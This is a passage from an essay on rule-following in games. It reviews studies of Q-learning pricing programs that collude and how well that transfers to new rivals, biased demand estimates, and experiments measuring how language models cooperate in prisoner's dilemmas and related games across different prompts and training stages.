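| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Both firms' | 67% | 13% |

(The first two studies measure collusion by profits and the third by prices. Calvano and colleagues' programs continued to learn after they changed partners.)

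Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that a rule fits the details of its training so closely that it fails elsewhere. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two pairs of programs that had settled on the same high price. The programs' tables gave the same response to that price but differed in many other rows. When a program from one pair competed with a program from the other, their prices never settled at the level both had charged in training.

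The training process helps explain why. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random choices alone update each cell about 20 times on average. About 95% of those updates happen in the first 250,000 rounds, and at the end of that period the rival still picks more than a third of its prices at random. Many estimates therefore reflect a rival that behaved quite differently from the one at the end of training. Once random choices become rare, the pair visits only a few rows and the rest of the table hardly affects its profits, but a new rival soon moves play into those neglected rows.

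Pricing programs may fail to cooperate even with a rival that is willing to. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their programs with an opponent that charged a high price until someone undercut it, and charged the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four rounds. A table of the same size could have contained a rule that cooperated with this opponent, so the failure came from the training rather than the coarseness of the rule.

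If the programs keep learning, they recover, much as most of Raine and Chittka's bumblebees learned to visit the other colour. Calvano and colleagues' new pairs needed less than a tenth of the original training time, but that can still take about 40,000 rounds, or more than four years at one price an hour.

### Good with one partner or good on average

Whether these rules are good depends on which rivals one averages over. Let u(r, j) be what a firm earns by following rule r against rival j. Training with a single partner k favours a rule with a high u(r, k). A firm that doesn't know whom it will face needs the rule with the highest

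Σ P(j) · u(r, j),

where P(j) is the probability of meeting rival j. The trained tables do well by the first standard and badly by the second. They are a poor illustration of Aumann's idea that rules fail only in exceptional situations, because any new rival is enough to make them fail, even one trained in exactly the same way.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion carries over better to new opponents when the programs use a simpler pricing rule. They let each program base its next price only on its own last price, which reduced the table from 400 rows to 20. Training then led to high profits only in some versions of the market, particularly those with high production costs. But wherever the programs colluded with their training partners, they colluded almost equally well with programs they had not trained with.

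But a program that follows the cruder rule ignores its rival's prices, so it can't respond to a cut. Suppose it has settled on a price of 1.78 in Calvano and colleagues' market. A rival that charges 1.60 will earn 0.355 in every round instead of 0.323, while the program's profit falls to 0.225. The rule does well on average if the other firms use similar programs, but badly if some of them look for rules to exploit.

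*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) measures how well a rule does with a given partner and how well it does against an opponent that plays the best response to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating and tit for tat both earn 3 per round with a cooperative partner. Against a best-responding opponent, tit for tat still earns 3 if the game is likely to continue, while always cooperating earns 0.

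Some of Luo and colleagues' Q-learning tables also kept colluding with an opponent that played its best response to them. Rules from another common learning method, which favours options that might still turn out to be good, colluded with their training partners but were often easy to exploit. A firm could train many tables and keep only those that did well in both tests, thereby selecting rules over a wider range of rivals than any single table was trained against.

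Luo and colleagues also let firms strategically choose their trained rules and how quickly to adapt them. When both firms had the same costs, collusion could be an equilibrium of this choice. Shorter games reduced collusion among Q-learning programs, and differences in costs reduced it substantially. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived cost differences well, but their programs had trained together. By contrast, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds support for the view that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

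### When a biased estimate earns more

The trained rules described so far failed because their training was too narrow. But a firm can also earn more with a rule that is consistently wrong about the market than with an accurate one. In *Naive analytics*, Berman and Heller (2025) study firms that use algorithms to estimate how sensitive demand is and then choose what looks best given the estimate. The algorithms may be biased, and in equilibrium each firm's bias is the best reply to the others' biases. When firms compete on price, they underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away, so they charge too much, and all of them earn more than in the Nash equilibrium.

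An invented example shows how this works. Two firms produce at no cost, and each one sells

30 − 5 × (its own price) + 4 × (its rival's price)

units. The true sensitivity is 5, because a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 5 sales if its rival does nothing. Each firm sets its price equal to its sales divided by its estimate of this number, which would be the most profitable price if the estimate were right. Both adjust until their prices settle. The table gives the firm's profit.

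| Firm's estimate | Rival's estimate is 5 | Rival's estimate is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 125 | 158 |
| 3 (too low) | 129 | 169 |

The firm earns more with the wrong estimate whichever estimate its rival uses. The wrong estimate makes it charge more, and the rival then raises its own price, which sends customers back to the firm. When both firms estimate 3, both charge 7.5. Either could earn 180 for a while by cutting its price to 6, so 7.5 is the wrong act given what the rival is charging. But a firm with the correct estimate would always make such cuts. The rival would respond by lowering its own price, and the firm would earn 158 instead of 169.

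The gap between rule and act arises here because the rule changes the situations the firm faces. Unlike in Heller and Winter's model, the rival doesn't need to see the rule, only to respond to the prices it produces. A far-sighted firm could get the same benefit without bias by taking the rival's response into account, but it would have to keep resisting the chance to earn 180, which the biased firm doesn't see.

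Although 3 is the wrong estimate of how much a firm's sales fall when only its own price rises, it is correct when the rival's price moves too. When both firms estimate 3, the rival raises its price by 0.5 for every 1 that the firm adds, so the firm's sales fall by 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3. An analyst who compared the firm's sales with its prices and ignored the rival would also estimate 3. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that such simple methods can produce high prices without threats. Even when firms experiment independently, their prices begin to move together, and this correlation drives prices up.

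Crude software could therefore give firms the profitable bias even if competition had not selected it. Berman and Heller's theory predicts that firms will overestimate how well their advertising works, and they cite evidence that firms do. But the effect of advertising is hard to measure, and firms could make the same mistake even if it did them no good. A better test would compare the bias across markets. A firm without competitors gains nothing from a biased estimate, so if competition selects the bias, the bias should be weakest where a firm has no rivals and strongest where rivals respond most to each other's prices.

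Biases that benefit each firm individually don't always benefit the firms as a group. In some markets, firms respond to a rival's aggressive move by becoming less aggressive themselves. For example, when firms compete by choosing how much to produce and one expands, the others produce less. Berman and Heller find that in such markets all firms earn lower profits than in the Nash equilibrium, even though each firm's bias is the best reply to the others' biases.

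## Language models in one-shot games

Unlike the pricing programs, which learned from the profits of the market in which they competed, language models have usually not been trained on the payoffs of the game they play. To have one play the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter describes the game in words and asks for a choice. Many models cooperate, even when the prompt says that no further round will follow. They may be following a rule that suits other situations, as Aumann thinks people do. Testing this requires knowing what their training rewarded.

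### What training rewards

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text. They then teach it to behave as an assistant, using example answers and pairs of answers in which people or other programs have judged which is better. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

None of these stages rewards the model with the points printed in a game. In the earlier notation, training selects a rule for some v other than the game payoff u, and different stages can favour very different behaviour. Suppose that 70% of the people who write about a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperate, that 70% of raters prefer a cooperative answer, and that the exam answer is to defect. Let f be the probability that the model cooperates. In the prediction stage, the model scores the logarithm of the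 probability it gave to the words that came next, so its average score is

0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.7. Apart from a constant, this is the formula that favoured the gene for matching the odds of wet and dry years. With ratings, the chance of giving the answer that a rater prefers is

0.7f + 0.3(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 1, just as the best guesser always says red.

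| Training stage | What it rewards | Cooperation it favours in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Giving a high probability to what people wrote | 70% |
| Ratings | Answers that raters prefer | 100% |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Correct solutions | 0%, if the game resembles an exam question |

Real models go through a mixture of these stages, and developers often limit how far the later stages can move a model from its earlier behaviour. Still, a model could cooperate or defect without comparing payoffs.

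Defecting isn't obviously the better act for a model. A model that cooperates gives up only a number in a text, not money as a person would, so defection is better only if the prompt sets a goal such as earning as many points as possible. The partner also matters. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity between the players can induce models to cooperate. Two copies of a model that read the same prompt will often choose alike, which gives them a reason to cooperate that Ann and Ben don't have.

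### When the future disappears

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's exchange by post. The prompt stated the number of rounds and gave the acts neutral names, such as "Option J". Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the game.

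The tenth round resembles a one-shot game. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known last round. Three models behaved very differently from people and from one another.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Against an opponent who plays tit for tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30, so last-round cooperation is a small mistake by this measure. Defecting in all ten earns only 5 + 9 = 14. GPT-5 Nano makes this much larger mistake by applying the answer to a one-shot game, defection, in a repeated one. This is the reverse of Aumann's account, in which people apply a rule suited to repeated games in a one-shot game. Gemini 3 Pro's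 behaviour needs no rule-rational explanation, because the model cooperates while that can benefit it and then stops.

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a terminal value for the Claude models, but accepts that they may instead not reason backwards from the last round. Their cooperation rate fell from nearly 100% to 57%, but some of their opponents always defected, so part of the decline may be retaliation. The decline therefore doesn't show that the models partly respond to the end of the game.

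A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Rates also changed greatly between generations. Google's rate rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50% to 1.5%. Such large differences would be surprising if human text alone determined how models play. They also make it risky to assume that newer models will behave like these.

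*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran a cleaner test, varying only what the models were told about the future. It gave 21 versions of seven small open models the same records of past play and the same payoffs, then told each version either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. The second prompt added that later rounds would reveal the model's act and that the goal was to maximise long-run points.

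In one of the games, each of three players can give up 0.6 points to give 0.6 to each of the other two. A player who gives nothing saves 0.6 in the current round. With a 99% chance of continuing, he can expect 99 more rounds. If the others would have kept giving but now stop for good, he loses 0.6 in each of those rounds, or about 59 points in total. Yet the prospect of further rounds barely changed cooperation in this kind of game.

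| Game | Cooperation in the final round | Cooperation with a 99% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Giving points to the other players | 61% | 64% |
| Paying into a common fund | 74% | 73% |
| Taking less from a shared resource | 44% | 59% |

In all three games, a player earns more in the current round by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The models responded clearly to the future only in the shared-resource game.

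This insensitivity would follow from a rule to cooperate whether or not the relationship will continue. Delton and colleagues' simulated agents behaved similarly, but they evolved in an environment that rewarded cooperation in repeated meetings. The language models may never have been in such an environment. A fixed preference for one of the two answers would also produce these figures.

Larger models sometimes respond to the chance of meeting again. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments where each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. When the chance rose from 10% to 25%, the Gemini model became less likely to return to cooperation after being exploited (from 3.4% to 1.7%) and after exploiting its opponent (from 20.2% to 12.8%). At 75%, it always defected.

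The paper is too harsh in describing the OpenAI model as defying game theory when it became more forgiving as the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one half, so a fall in that chance from 90% to 75% is no reason to stop cooperating. The drop to a 25% chance of another round is a reason to stop, and the paper reports that only Gemini became steadily more ruthless as the chance of ending rose.

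### Does reasoning make models selfish?

A model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) takes its title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's study of quick and slow human decisions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) claims that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

Newer experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open models through several classic games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. An instruction to reason step by step lowered the cooperation rate of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 100% to 1%. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), three larger models always cooperated when they answered directly,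 while a small one nearly always defected. Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently end the larger models' cooperation, and letting them reason privately made their play highly variable.

Even when reasoning lowers cooperation, the model may not have worked out which move is best. It may be recalling the usual exam solution to the prisoner's dilemma, which ends with "defect". Distinguishing recall from calculation requires a game in which the familiar answer is wrong.

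Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that the responder got 40 points out of 100 for refusing, instead of nothing. A responder who follows the payoffs should then refuse any offer below 40. This makes it wrong to accept any positive offer, which is the textbook answer for a selfish player in the standard game. The human habit of refusing offers below about a third of the total is also wrong here. The models faced fixed offers between 10 and 50, with 20 games at each level.

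| Model | Response when refusing paid 40 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Refused offers of 10 to 37 over 95% of the time and accepted 40 or more |
| Qwen3-32B | Refused offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted everything, including 10 |

R1-Distill was the only one of the twelve models trained specifically to reason, and the only one to put its limit in the right place. Two others moved their limits part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. R1-Distill still cooperated in 73% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can respond well to payoffs without consistently defecting. A single small model can't show what reasoning training does in general, but the result is evidence against a simple link between reasoning and greed.

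*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) suggests why the effect might vary. Reasoning helps a model act on its beliefs about the opponent, whether or not they are correct. When the model is uncertain, it tends to defect. Reasoning could therefore raise cooperation with a partner the model has identified as a reciprocator and lower it with a stranger.

### Imitation, recognition and wording

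Language models may play one-shot games by following a rule adapted to repeated interactions, but three other explanations are possible. They may imitate human norms, draw on training text about a famous game, or react to details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the game.

If models imitate people, they should cooperate less with strangers. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared play with fixed and changing partners.

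| Player | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 29% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

Gemma's decline of 5 percentage points was the largest of any model. Phi changed in the opposite direction to people. Bin Tareaf found a similar failure in public goods games. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed about as much as people do. By the tenth round none did, because people's contributions usually fall and most of the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models may have learned how people begin these games, but they haven't learned when people stop cooperating, which is the part of the norm that matters for explaining one-shot cooperation.

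Recognition of a familiar game explains some odd results better. In the ordinary ultimatum game, Qwen3-32B had no clear limit below which it refused offers, but when refusing earned 40 points it adopted one close to the human limit of about a third. Bin Tareaf also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always more profitable. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is well known in the original game, but in this version it was less profitable than cooperating. However, models that could name the game showed no consistent difference in behaviour.

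Recognition can also favour defection. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas consisting only of payoffs, and the vast majority of models defected. They were more cooperative in realistic stories, but adding explicit payoffs to the stories made them more selfish. A bare table of payoffs may trigger recall of textbook examples, but it also makes the payoffs easier to compare, so this experiment can't separate recall from calculation.

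The wording of a prompt can change how often a model cooperates even when it adds no information. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the prompt listed the two acts, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. Most changes of format had much smaller effects. They were statistically significant in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as telling the model to be self-interested, were significant in 56 of 111. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation also depends on the scale of the payoffs. This is hard to justify, because multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the best act for a player who maximises average points.

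Each explanation predicts a different response to changes in the experiment.

| Change | Imitating people | Recalling a famous game | Reacting to wording | Following the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New story and new names for the acts | Changes as people's choices would | Familiar answer may disappear | Changes | Stays the same |
| New payoffs that make the familiar answer a bad one | Changes as people's choices would | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
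| One round instead of many | Cooperates less | Depends on the answer it recalls | May change either way | Defects in the single round |
| Acts listed in the opposite order | Little change | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |

If a model follows a rule tuned to repeated dealings, its behaviour should stay the same when the prompt changes the names and the order, depend on whether the partner has cooperated before, and change too little when the prompt says that the game is one-shot. No single change to the prompt can establish all of this, so an experimenter has to combine several. The experimenter also has to test people on the altered games, because nobody knows in advance how people would respond to an ultimatum game in which refusing pays 40.

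Two papers provide tools for comparing a language model's choices across descriptions of the same game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines two descriptions of a game as payoff-equivalent if each act in one corresponds to an act in the other with the same payoffs. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a statistical model to a language model's choices under some descriptions and checks how well the fitted model predicts choices under a new description. Good predictions would suggest that the language model applies one rule to the game, however the prompt describes it.

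### Comparing a model before and after training

Changing the prompt can show what rule a model follows, but finding out how the model acquired that rule requires changing the training while keeping the game the same. Liu and colleagues came close to this by comparing three released versions of each of their seven models. The first was trained only to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds and could see the previous 40.

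In the game of giving points to others, the text-predicting versions of the models cooperated about 54% of the time. The rate fell to 14% after training on example answers and to 10% after the final training stage. When each gift takes 0.6 points from the giver and adds 1.2 to the others, a player averages 2 + 0.6 × (the cooperation rate) points per round. At the average cooperation rates for gifts that double in value, that is about 2.32 points before the assistant training and 2.05 after it. Training that presumably made the models better assistants lowered the average score of groups of them in this game.

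But the text-predicting versions may not have followed a cooperative rule in the first place. SmolLM2's gave points away over 99% of the time at every payoff tested, while the one behind Nvidia's Nemotron did so at most 1% of the time. Models that choose the same act regardless of its payoff may hardly be responding to the game. The later versions responded more to payoffs in most of the games, though still weakly.

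Training also changed how models react to past rounds. When they could see 40 rounds instead of 2, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 percentage point in the text-predicting versions, 8 in those trained on example answers and 11 in the final ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model and its partner keep answering each other's defection with more defection. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in an older model, GPT-4, which always defected after its partner had defected once.

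Compared with training on example answers alone, the final stage of training raised contributions to a common fund by almost 9 percentage points in one-shot decisions but lowered them by about 1 point in repeated play. The seven models varied widely, so neither figure is reliable for a particular model. But a model's behaviour in a single round is a poor guide to the rule it follows when partners can respond.

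### Training models on games

Researchers can also train a model on one game and test it on others. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for moral behaviour in games, using several reward functions based on utilitarian and deontological ethics. The trained model applied what it had learned to similar games. *MoralReason* argues that this is weak evidence of a general moral rule, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training games. A model that has learned to choose the cooperative cell in one payoff table may well choose the corresponding cell in another.

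*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested whether training on one game transfers to games with a different structure. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4o on examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One version learned from the choices of a purely selfish player, the other from those of a player with a moral motive. In a trust game, the moral version handed over its money 99% of the time and reciprocated 88% of the time.

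In the ultimatum game, however, the two versions behaved almost alike. Both always proposed equal splits, and the selfish version accepted offers 56% of the time, compared with 49% for the moral one. Self-interest can explain the equal offers but not the selfish version's refusals. The trained behaviour therefore carried over to some games, but the training didn't produce a general rule of maximising one's own payoff. Behaviour in other games seems to have come from an older habit or something else in GPT-4o's original training.

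Training can change behaviour without changing the beliefs that would justify it. *Social Priors* (2026) gave models either prosocial or antisocial training and then let them send up to $10 to an unfamiliar person in a trust game. OLMo sent $2.30 before this training, $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. When asked separately how much they would get back if they sent the full $10, the prosocial version predicted $12.60 and the antisocial version, despite sending less, predicted $13.20. By both estimates, sending everything would have made a profit.

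Peysakhovich and Rand also had to separate habits from expectations. OLMo's stated expectations can't explain the difference between its two versions, which looks more like a habit of giving. But a model's answer to a separate question, like a person's, may not reveal what guides its choices. Evidence about the partner can also override the habit. In one test where the partner's record contained ten reciprocal exchanges, prosocial and antisocial models sent almost the same amounts, $8.90 and $9.00.

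*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning on several social dilemmas. Unlike the methods above, this selects a rule by the points it earns in play, as repeated dealings do in Aumann's account. Copies of a small Qwen model trained with a method called Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate with one another and with a partner that always cooperated, but to defect against one that always defected. The result held across eight training runs, with 256 test games for each.

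Testing with different partners matters for language models, as it did for the pricing programs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* compared models' play with four simple rules and found that several rules often fitted the same ten rounds. A partner who defects helps to tell the rules apart and shows whether training has made a model easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes this risk in earlier work on models with ethical constraints.

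Reinforcement learning on game payoffs can thus produce the sort of reciprocal rule that Aumann's theory starts from. Under that theory, such a rule will misfire in a one-shot game. Researchers could test this by repeating Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment with models. They would train some copies of a model on the payoffs of long games and others on the payoffs of short games, then give every copy the same one-shot games with the acts renamed. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) uses a similar design on a larger scale. It trains a separate copy of each small model on each of 15 games and tests every copy on all 15, shuffling the names of the acts, but it scores the copies by how closely they match Nash equilibrium.

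The dictator game would again be the most informative. If the copies are told in the prompt that the game is one-shot and that they should maximise their points, a copy that follows the payoffs will keep everything, whichever games it was trained on. If copies from the long games give more than copies from the short ones, they are applying a rule that earned points in training to a game where it loses points.
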